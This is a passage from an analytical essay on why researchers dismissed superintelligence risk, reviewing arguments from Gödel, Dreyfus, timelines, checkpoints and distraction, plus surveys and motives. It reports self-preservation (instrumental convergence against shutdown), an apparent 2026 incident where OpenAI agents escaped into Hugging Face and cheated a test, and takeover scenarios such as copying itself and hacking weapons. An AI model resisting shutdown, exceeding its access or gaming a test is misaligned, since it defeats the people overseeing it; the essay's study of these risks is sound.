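Turing (1950) had already answered an argument of this kind. He accepted that every particular machine has such limits, but pointed out that people had merely stated, without proof, that the human intellect doesn't. This reply attacks the claim that a person can always see that the sentence is true, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam found a more precise problem with that claim. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can work that out as well. To do better than the machine, a person must know that its system is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* adds an objection from Paul Benacerraf, who thought we might be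 unable to write down the Gödel sentence of a system as complicated as a human mind.

Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than settled policy, because people drop their contradictions when they notice them. But a person could have a contradiction that nobody ever notices.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. In the later version, he supposes that some formal system captures all of his reasoning, adds that he knows his reasoning is sound, and derives a contradiction. Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott supports this doubt with the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which no one showed to be wrong for eleven years. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes and that only "unassailable"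 truths count, but McDermott finds "unassailable" too vague to be useful.

Even if Lucas were right, his argument would matter little for superintelligence risk. Lucas wrote that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He expected machines to outdo people at many things, and admitted that the question that defeats each machine is trivial. A machine that can't assert its own Gödel sentence could still be better than any person at engineering, persuasion and war. Penrose didn't rule out artificial minds. He told Times Higher Education (*The ascendancy of man*) that a genuinely intelligent non-human device is possible in principle, but "certainly is not going to be via computing".

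Recent progress in AI doesn't affect the logic of this argument. But AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in 2026, so any limit Gödel's theorem puts on machines doesn't prevent them from doing advanced mathematics.

### Impossibility: skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that computers would fail at much humbler tasks. In Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the argument runs roughly like this:

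1. A digital computer can work only with facts and rules that somebody has made explicit.
2. Everyday intelligence depends on an open-ended background that nobody could make explicit.
3. So a digital computer can't have everyday intelligence.

Dreyfus used the example of betting on horses. A gambler usually looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but sometimes what matters is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. People keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention and notice them when they become important. A machine could never finish checking every possibly relevant fact, but if it ignored most of them, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would catch. Dreyfus found a similar difficulty in language. The meaning of each word depends on its context, which is made of other words, so a machine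 that has to determine every meaning exactly would need to know the other words' meanings before it could determine the first.

He drew up a table of intellectual tasks and the kinds of program that could do them. For translating natural languages, guessing riddles and recognizing distorted patterns, he wrote "None".

The best reply is that nobody has to make the facts explicit. A modern language model learns from an enormous amount of text, as a training program adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the text well. No programmer enters the fact that allergies can slow a horse down. The model also represents each word based on the words around it and refines these representations together, so it doesn't have to fix one word's meaning before starting on the next. Such models run on digital computers, and they translate well and can solve riddles.

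Dreyfus came close to anticipating this. He quoted a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that language and pattern recognition might need a computer that works with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Artificial neural networks fit that description quite well. But Dreyfus was sure that no digital computer could work this way, and the only prototype he knew of was the human brain. He was right that researchers would not succeed by writing down rules, but he underestimated what digital computers could do. Recent AI has damaged this argument more than any other argument for impossibility, though it still has some force for physical skills, where progress has been slower.

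Dreyfus at least argued from what he thought a computer is, while many people argue only from the machines they have seen. Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience and doing "something really new", and noted that they usually gave no support for these claims. He suspected that they had seen thousands of crude machines and generalized from them, much as English children may decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Brooks's Roomba example has the same weakness if we take it as evidence about machines in general.

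### Impossibility: intelligence is not one quantity

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Yampolskiy lists this claim among the objections he left for later work. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, has similarly argued that intelligence is always specialized for particular kinds of problem. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, which we judge subjectively. He points out that a machine that passes the bar exam may still be unable to practise law.

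The argument has a simple form:

1. Intelligence is a collection of different abilities with no common scale.
2. Without a common scale, nothing can be more intelligent than people overall.
3. So the idea of superintelligence is confused.

Even if there is no common scale of intelligence, superintelligence can still be defined. A machine is superintelligent if, at nearly every cognitive task, it performs far better than the best human at that task. This definition compares performance one task at a time, so it doesn't require adding skill at chess to skill at poetry. If somebody can outrun, outswim and outlift you, you don't need a formula for athletic ability to know who is the better athlete. A machine could be dangerous even if it were far better than humans only at planning, hacking and persuasion.

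Kelly's point counts against people who imagine a machine with an IQ of 10,000, as if intelligence were a single quantity that could simply be increased. It also gives a reason to expect machines to overtake people at different tasks in different years. Kaplan is right that exam scores can mislead, but he also reports that researchers across Stanford say AI is revolutionizing their fields, so he evidently accepts that AI is useful outside exams.

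Kaplan also argues that self-improvement can't go on forever. Suppose a programmer speeds up a web browser so that it fetches a page in one second instead of ten, and then in a tenth of a second. The browser will never fetch the page before the user asks for it, so the improvements must end. This is true, but Yampolskiy replies that a limit offers no protection if it is above human ability. Even in Kaplan's example, the browser becomes a hundred times faster. To rule out superintelligence, Kaplan would have to show that the limit for machines is close to the level of the best people, and the browser example is not evidence of that.

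### Distance

Brooks and Ng were not saying that superintelligence was impossible. Their public argument was closer to this:

1. Superintelligence is many decades or even centuries away.
2. We don't need to do anything yet about a danger that far away.
3. So we can ignore it for now.

The second step is wrong because when we need to start work depends on how long the work will take, as well as on how far away the danger is. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that is certain to hit the Earth in fifty years and would kill everybody. If it would take ten years to build and test something that could deflect it, we could in principle wait forty years before starting. If it would take forty-five, we could wait only five. People who say that superintelligence is too distant to worry about seldom estimate how long it would take to make it safe.

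Uncertainty about the date makes waiting more dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that superintelligence arrives within fifty years, and that making it safe would take twenty years of work. Someone who waits thirty years to start, planning to finish by the middle of that forecast, accepts a 50% chance of being too late.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, points out that a large meteor could wipe us out, but society spends relatively little on preventing this because a strike is so unlikely. The essay argues that we should treat superintelligence similarly. The comparison makes sense, but it depends on how unlikely a strike is, not how far off. If astronomers found a rock on course to hit us, we would spend a great deal, even if it were fifty years away. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys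 humanity's future in the next hundred years at about one in a million. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Anyone who wants to treat the two risks alike has to explain why the researchers' figure is thousands of times too high.

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is flawed for a different reason, which is that companies are spending heavily on more capable AI while nobody is trying to send billions of people to Mars. Yampolskiy quotes a closer comparison, in which people plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat there.

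A better argument for waiting is that nobody knew in 2015 what a superintelligent machine would look like. The asteroid comparison doesn't answer this, because we know what asteroids are and how they move. The computer scientist Michael Littman said that year that designing safety mechanisms for a superintelligent machine was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Ng also thought the future was too uncertain for useful work. Yampolskiy replies that researchers, himself included, have published a great deal on AI safety. But that is consistent with Littman's argument, because the number of papers doesn't show that any of them will help.

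Later developments are a better reply to Littman than Yampolskiy's was. By 2026 engineers had systems to experiment on, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so they no longer had to guess what the technology would look like. A superintelligent machine could still work quite differently from these systems, in which case some of today's research would be wasted. That is a reason to choose research carefully, but it is a much weaker reason for doing nothing than it was in 2015. The premise that superintelligence is centuries away is also harder to defend now that AI can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

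### Harmlessness: machines have no drive to dominate

LeCun has argued that people want resources and influence because evolution gave them those drives, which helped our ancestors survive. Engineers have no reason to build such drives into a machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees that a wish to dominate comes from our evolutionary history and is no part of intelligence itself. Their argument can be put in three steps:

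1. Humans seek power because evolution gave them a drive to do so.
2. Machines did not evolve, and nobody needs to give them this drive.
3. So machines will not seek power.

The conclusion follows only if nothing but a drive could make a machine seek power. The usual reply, which is part of Russell's account of the risk, is that a goal could do it too. If a machine chooses plans by how likely they are to achieve its goal, then for most goals, other things being equal, plans in which it keeps running will score higher than plans in which somebody shuts it down. The machine doesn't need a separate drive to survive. Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence, and it applies to harmless goals as well as malicious ones.

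Swoboda and colleagues write that an AI would therefore be likely to prioritize its own continued operation, whatever its purpose. But the argument shows only that most goals give a machine some reason to avoid shutdown, and other reasons may outweigh it. A machine that has almost finished its task gains little from staying on. Resisting might be risky, or the designers might have managed to make obeying shutdown commands part of its goal. Some programs don't make plans about their own operation at all.

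LeCun had an answer to this reply. He wrote that people say a robot told to fetch coffee would destroy everything in its way and work out how to stop anyone from turning it off. He thought that to build such a robot, we would have to be brilliant engineers who were also "extremely stupid and careless", because we had left out the obvious safeguards. He had argued that machines lack dangerous motives, but here he argues that engineers will prevent them. He may be right, but this is a prediction about how well a difficult project will go, and it doesn't support the idea that nobody needs to work on the problem.

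Kaplan thinks the Hugging Face break-in supports his side. According to his account in Persuasion, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against this sort of behaviour and told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The model reasoned that material held by Hugging Face would help, and it used flaws in both companies' systems to get it and cheat on the test. Then it finished the task and reported its results. Kaplan takes this as proof that the model had no goals of its own, because it did nothing else once it was free.

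He is right that the model showed no sign of wanting freedom, but the worry about instrumental goals never depended on that. The model escaped because escaping helped it with a task that people had set, which is the pattern Russell and Bostrom had warned about. The escape is only modest evidence of how AI behaves in ordinary use, since OpenAI had asked for attacks and removed the safeguards. But it does count against Kaplan's prediction that a superintelligent AI would just "sit there waiting for some input". Because customers want them, companies now sell agents that work for long periods without input. Etzioni was correct that intelligence and autonomy are different things, but the distinction is not very reassuring when developers are building systems with both.

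Another argument is that a superintelligent system would be harmless because it would understand our values. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that she didn't believe such a system would fail to care about our values, such as that killing all humans is wrong. Older warnings often compared AI to a genie or god who grants a wish too literally, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Present-day AI has made that story less convincing. Kaplan's car takes "the grocery store" to mean his usual Safeway, and language models mostly grasp what people mean. However, a machine can understand what people value without caring about it, just as a swindler may understand a victim's wishes perfectly. Mitchell's argument also requires that whatever understands our values will adopt them, and better language models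 are no evidence for that.

### Harmlessness: people can stop it

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, responded to the idea of AI causing human extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought that people would then turn the computers off. Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof Doomsday Computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks with the essay by Richards and colleagues into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

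1. Before a superintelligent machine could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons, and fail to switch it off.
2. At each of these checkpoints, people have an opportunity to step in.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues mostly dispute the claim that people could still intervene once a superintelligent machine exists. They argue that a machine much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off. They find intervention before superintelligence more promising, but it would require developers to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and competitors to agree to hold back. They doubt that either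 would happen, noting that no leading lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

Their case against the later checkpoints relies largely on the definition of superintelligence. This makes the case somewhat too easy, because being very clever doesn't by itself produce computer chips. Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people to mine metals, build power plants and lay cables, and that robotics is advancing far more slowly than software. They expect a superintelligent machine to recognize this and preserve humanity, as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. This is a serious objection to stories in which everybody dies within a week of the first superintelligent program. It is less reassuring about the long run, because Richards and colleagues accept that a fully automated economy would remove the dependence. Being useful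 also doesn't keep anyone in charge, since farmers depend on their cows and keep them alive but give them no say in how the farm is run.

People also don't always do what they can. Governments can prevent nuclear war by not starting one, but nobody concludes from this that the risk is negligible. The events of 2026 partly support each side. People did step in after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Both companies fixed the flaws, and OpenAI paused part of its development. But the system they caught was far from superintelligent, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked that year for help creating the means to slow development, which suggests those means did not yet exist.

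A related argument is that all the blame lies with people. Kaplan writes that if somebody ordered an AI to wipe out humanity, "that's on us". In the general version, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can threaten our survival only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice. We have plenty of other reasons to work on those failings, the argument goes, so we hardly need to study superintelligence as well. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the premise about human failings is either doubtful or empty. Researchers working separately, none of them careless, might produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could insist that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but then every accident with any technology is due to human failings, and the premise doesn't help us decide what to fix. The conclusion is the weakest part,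 because finding out which failings matter most requires studying how a disaster with superintelligent AI could happen, which is the research the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Distraction

The last common objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms that AI is doing already. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI researcher, regards such talk as a diversion by the same people who pour money into AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* complained that it helps those companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, there are two premises:

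1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.

Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. As for politicians, the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They also cite a review by Erich Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose, and that AI ethics organizations kept receiving funding.

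This evidence shows that present harms still received attention. It can't show how much attention they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, which is the critics' question. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs, for example over whether to spend effort on removing bias from training data. Their verdict is a fair reading of the evidence so far, but they haven't shown that the critics are wrong.

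Richards and colleagues make the objection more carefully. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems. They think extinction through superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely, while surveillance, disinformation and the misuse of AI by armies and authoritarian governments are already here. They conclude that extinction shouldn't be a *global* priority. They still want some research on it to continue, so they aren't dismissing the risk. But they believe the probability is extremely low mainly because of the checkpoints and AI's dependence on people, so a reader who finds those arguments weak has little reason to accept their ranking.

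They also compare the case for worrying to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. If we count extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes it more important than every other problem, and they rightly object that nobody sets priorities this way. Yampolskiy invites the criticism when he multiplies "even a tiniest probability" by "the infinite value of the Universe". But most of the case for concern doesn't use infinities. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, more than five times the death toll of the Second World War on most estimates. What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026 doesn't change this arithmetic or make the distraction argument stronger or weaker. Critics who want governments to put present harms first have to argue either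 that 5% is much too high or that money spent on the risk would do very little to reduce it.

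## Why the dismissal spread: past failures, careers and psychology

Most of the reasons researchers gave for dismissing superintelligence risk lower its probability, but not close to zero. Many researchers were still very confident, so something besides argument probably contributed. Critics have blamed the field's own failed promises, the subject's association with science fiction, daily work with systems that break, ignorance of the arguments, and money and self-image. It is easy to invent a psychological explanation for an opinion one dislikes, so each of these needs evidence. If a proposed cause is real, people more affected by it should be more dismissive, or people should have become less dismissive when it went away.

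### Failed promises

The founders of AI were extremely optimistic. In a 1957 talk, published with Allen Newell the next year, Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, marks all four as false. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, forty years after Simon's forecast.

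Governments had funded much of this work and began to question its results. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of AI had had the major impact its researchers had promised. His main technical criticism concerned combinatorial explosion. With ten choices at each step, there are a thousand possible three-step plans but 10²⁰ twenty-step plans, so a program that searches through plans may solve a toy problem but fail on a larger one. British support for AI then shrank to a few universities. The US Defense Department's research agency also cut its AI funding in the 1970s, partly because Congress wanted it to fund only work with a direct military use.

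Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. These were expensive to maintain, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. This slump and the earlier one are known as AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell sharply after promises failed.

After that, a researcher who talked about human-level machines risked reminding people of Simon. In 2005 the journalist John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". LeCun complained in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. These researchers had lost money and reputation because of grand claims, so they had a motive to disown such claims whether or not they were true.

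But researchers also learned from the winters that human-level AI was harder than the field's founders had thought. By 1990 they had more than thirty years of evidence for this, and anyone who concluded that it would not arrive by 2015 was right. One way to tell prudence from honest learning is to compare what researchers said in public with what they said in private. Those who were protecting their careers should have been more worried in private, while those who had learned from experience should have said the same thing in both settings. Russell's impression that senior colleagues were privately concerned fits prudence, and so does the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys, where nobody had to put their name to an answer. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody surveyed the same people both publicly and privately.

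In either case the winters can explain only claims about dates, not the claim that superintelligence would be harmless.

### Science fiction

Novels and films about murderous machines were popular long before most scientists wrote about the risk, so a scientist who raises it can sound like they are describing a film. Some scientists also worked on fiction. Good and Minsky both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Vinge wrote novels.

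Critics still use the comparison to science fiction to dismiss the risk. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligence outwits world leaders and destroys humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, calling some of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". The same attitude was common in defence. According to *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, strategists and military experts could until recently "chortle and snort" while the AI futurists were escorted out of the room.

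Marcus's sneering phrase may contain a valid criticism. *AI 2027* is a story with many specific events, and each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole has a chance of about 11%. This is a reason to doubt that particular story, but only weak evidence against the general claim that people might lose control of superintelligent machines, which could happen in many other ways. Some researchers probably made the mistake of rejecting the general claim along with the story, but there are no figures on how many.

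### Working with systems that fail

People who build AI see it fail every day. In 2015 Bengio told *Popular Science* that most people did not realize how primitive the systems were. Heavy users of AI say similar things now. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in November 2026 that superintelligence would come by 2030, a reader who uses AI at work every day replied, "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel (2026) partly agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He had been arguing for a year and a half that the models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive.

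Knowing how a system fails is a large part of expertise, and outsiders who have seen only the demonstration tend to overrate it. Experts' familiarity with failures therefore justifies some of their scepticism as well as causing it. But today's failures show how good the systems are, not how fast they are improving. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 people complained that a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. In each of those years a mathematician could have accurately listed what the models got wrong, but the list would have been a poor guide to the next year.

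Even people who measure AI progress carefully can underestimate it. Ajeya Cotra, who was not a sceptic, works at METR, an organization that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January of that year she guessed that by December the best model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours, and by early March a new one managed about twelve. The new measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. If she could fall behind in two months, a researcher who relied on an impression formed a few years earlier could easily be badly out of date.

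### Not knowing the arguments

The sceptics may never have encountered the arguments they were rejecting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey designed to test this. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about a hundred doctoral students and the fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme that also supported the survey. The 111 people who replied, about 10%, all had graduate training or professional experience in machine learning.

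Respondents rated how well they knew several technical terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to stay switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, and 58% with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. These are large gaps, but experts often don't know the terms used in a neighbouring speciality. For example, 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a topic from ordinary machine learning.

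Field also asked how far people agreed with various statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
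| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who knew the safety terms were more worried, but not by much. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. This difference is more striking, but fewer than thirty people knew the term, so the 15% is about four people.

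Even a solid correlation would not show that familiarity with the terms causes worry, because people who find a subject worrying are more likely to read about it than people who think it is nonsense. Astrologers know the vocabulary of astrology much better than astronomers do, but that doesn't mean astronomers would believe in it if they read more. The sample had very few safety researchers (the averages in the table fit a group of just seven), but they were both familiar with the terms and worried, so they could have produced much of a correlation this small.

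Field's survey included an experiment that avoids this problem. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. If ignorance of the arguments caused the scepticism, reading them should have reduced it. One text was from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, and another was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Readers liked Russell's text best, but opinions hardly changed whichever text they read, and Field found no significant effect. The test was weak because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes, which is too short for most people to give up a settled professional opinion.

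Many respondents also seem not to have needed the vocabulary to think the risks deserved concern. Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", at least 40% must have fallen into both groups, if roughly the same people answered both questions. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the dismissal. One respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AGI will develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans "like many movies", and Russell's account of the risk requires neither consciousness nor a wish to eliminate anyone. But Field's data don't support the stronger view that most sceptics would change their minds if they read the literature.

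### Money and self-image

AI researchers need grants or customers, most would rather not be regulated, and nobody likes to think that their life's work may do enormous harm. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to be able to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His statement is direct evidence that a job can limit what a person says, but not that it changes what they believe. Bengio described an effect on his own thinking when he said in 2023 that he had known of the arguments for years and had looked away, partly because it is hard to accept that work you are proud of could be harmful.

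If money were the main cause, people in industry should be much more dismissive than academics. In Field's sample, they were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. Only about fourteen respondents worked in industry, so neither difference means much. The 2026 statement by more than a thousand employees of AI companies is better evidence against this explanation, because their salaries and shares depended on AI as much as anyone's. Financial interest may have kept some researchers quiet in 2015, but it doesn't prevent people from worrying.

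### People who changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio have held both views and have said what changed their minds. Before 2023, Hinton thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, or more. He changed his mind after seeing language models do things like explain why a joke is funny, and after concluding that digital networks have an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of one network can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking. Bengio gave ChatGPT and its successor as his main reason.

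By their own accounts, Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly because of what the machines could do. That fits the explanation that researchers dismissed the risk because they worked every day with systems that failed, since both men grew more worried when the systems stopped failing in the old ways. It fits poorly with the explanation that researchers didn't know the arguments, at least for Bengio, who already knew them. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, and all three had worked on neural networks through years when most of the field thought the approach was a dead end. But LeCun saw the same language models in 2023 and called the fears preposterous, so having lived through the same AI winters and ridicule evidently doesn't determine what a researcher will conclude.

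A larger group revised their views in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had worked inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Two weeks later Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Patel had expected it to take most of a decade, and moved his forecast to 2030 at the latest. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was speeding up AI research much more than he had realized. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, admitted that their model had been wrong. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by that date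 below 4%.

None of these people had dismissed the risk, so their testimony is about why even worried people expected slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that the revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. He asked whether people had really needed three visitors from METR before they believed it. Apparently many had, understandably, since a company that sells AI has a motive to say that its AI is improving fast. Distrust of the companies' motives had kept people from revising their forecasts sooner. A report from outsiders removed only some of that distrust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

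People also often misjudge what caused their own opinions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality, and when asked about position, almost all denied that it had mattered. A scientist who changes sides will naturally remember being persuaded by evidence, which sounds better than following respected colleagues or no longer having to worry about embarrassing an employer. People who become alarmed are also more newsworthy than people who become less worried. Kokotajlo's team had pushed its predicted dates back before bringing them forward again, and we should count both changes when judging whether its predictions follow the evidence.

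### What the believers gain

The believers have motives too. IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026) reports that Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using fear of AI to build hype before they sell shares to the public. The technology critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products seem powerful and their ordinary harms seem minor. (Burry had an interest of his own, since his fund disclosed bets against two AI-related companies in 2025.)

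The charge of hype is easier to check for claims about progress than for claims about danger. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of results and found the company leaders only a little too optimistic. Things they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Benjamin Todd had argued for short timelines, so he isn't a neutral judge, but by his own scoring he had been too cautious. This suggests that the leaders' forecasts were not mainly sales talk. Nobody can yet score their warnings about extinction in the same way. The warnings would be odd advertising, since they invite regulation and frighten some customers, though they can also make the product seem powerful.

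Self-selection probably distorts opinion among safety researchers more than money does, and once in the field they also depend on colleagues and funders who share their worry. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that these researchers are sincere but suspects that they take an unadmitted pleasure in imagining the apocalypse. He finds it odd that people can put the chance of catastrophe within a year at perhaps 20% and then discuss it in clinical prose, when most people who believed that would be terrified. Their calm tone might explain why outsiders doubt them, but it doesn't make the 20% estimate wrong.

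### A belief's cause and its truth

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but its reading isn't evidence of the temperature, because it would show 20 in any weather. Similarly, a researcher who dismissed superintelligence risk to please a funder may have been right, but the dismissal gives us little reason to think so.

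How much a dismissal loses as evidence depends on how often people would have made it even if it were false. Suppose that, without any pressure, a researcher would publicly dismiss the risk 80% of the time if it were negligible and 20% of the time if it were serious. The dismissal is then four times as likely if the risk is negligible. This likelihood ratio of 4 would move a listener from even odds to 80% confidence that the risk was negligible. Now suppose that talk of superintelligence can ruin a career, which raises those rates to 90% and 75%. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the same listener should end up only about 55% confident. These numbers are invented, but they show how pressure can make a statement nearly worthless as evidence without making it false.

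The proposed causes differ a great deal by this test. Researchers who feared sounding like a film would have dismissed the danger whether or not it was real, so their dismissal tells us almost nothing. Researchers who were sceptical because they saw their systems fail every day had a better reason, since the systems would fail less if human-level AI were close. Their scepticism was decent evidence in 2015 that AGI was not a year or two away, but poor evidence about 2040. Shared pressures also make the number of sceptics misleading, because a hundred researchers who all remember the same funding collapse did not form their views independently.

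Statements against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight, whichever side they support. Hinton gave up a post at Google to speak freely, which makes his warning stronger evidence than the same words from a company about to sell shares. The employees who asked for help in slowing AI down also seem to have spoken against their interests, although a slowdown that binds every competitor would hurt a leading company less than slowing down alone. Likewise, if a well-known safety researcher said the risk was much smaller than they had thought, that would be stronger evidence than another dismissal from someone who had never been worried.

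## Experts who said flight, nuclear energy and spaceflight would not come

The argument from past mistakes depends on cases in which an expert sincerely and confidently ruled out a technology shortly before it arrived. People who write about AI keep citing the same few cases, often in a single sentence each. Fuller accounts show that several of the speakers weren't experts on the technology and that some claimed less than people remember.

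### Flight

Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, made the most detailed case against the aeroplane in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold (2³) but its wing area only fourfold (2²), so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. Because this favours small machines, he predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

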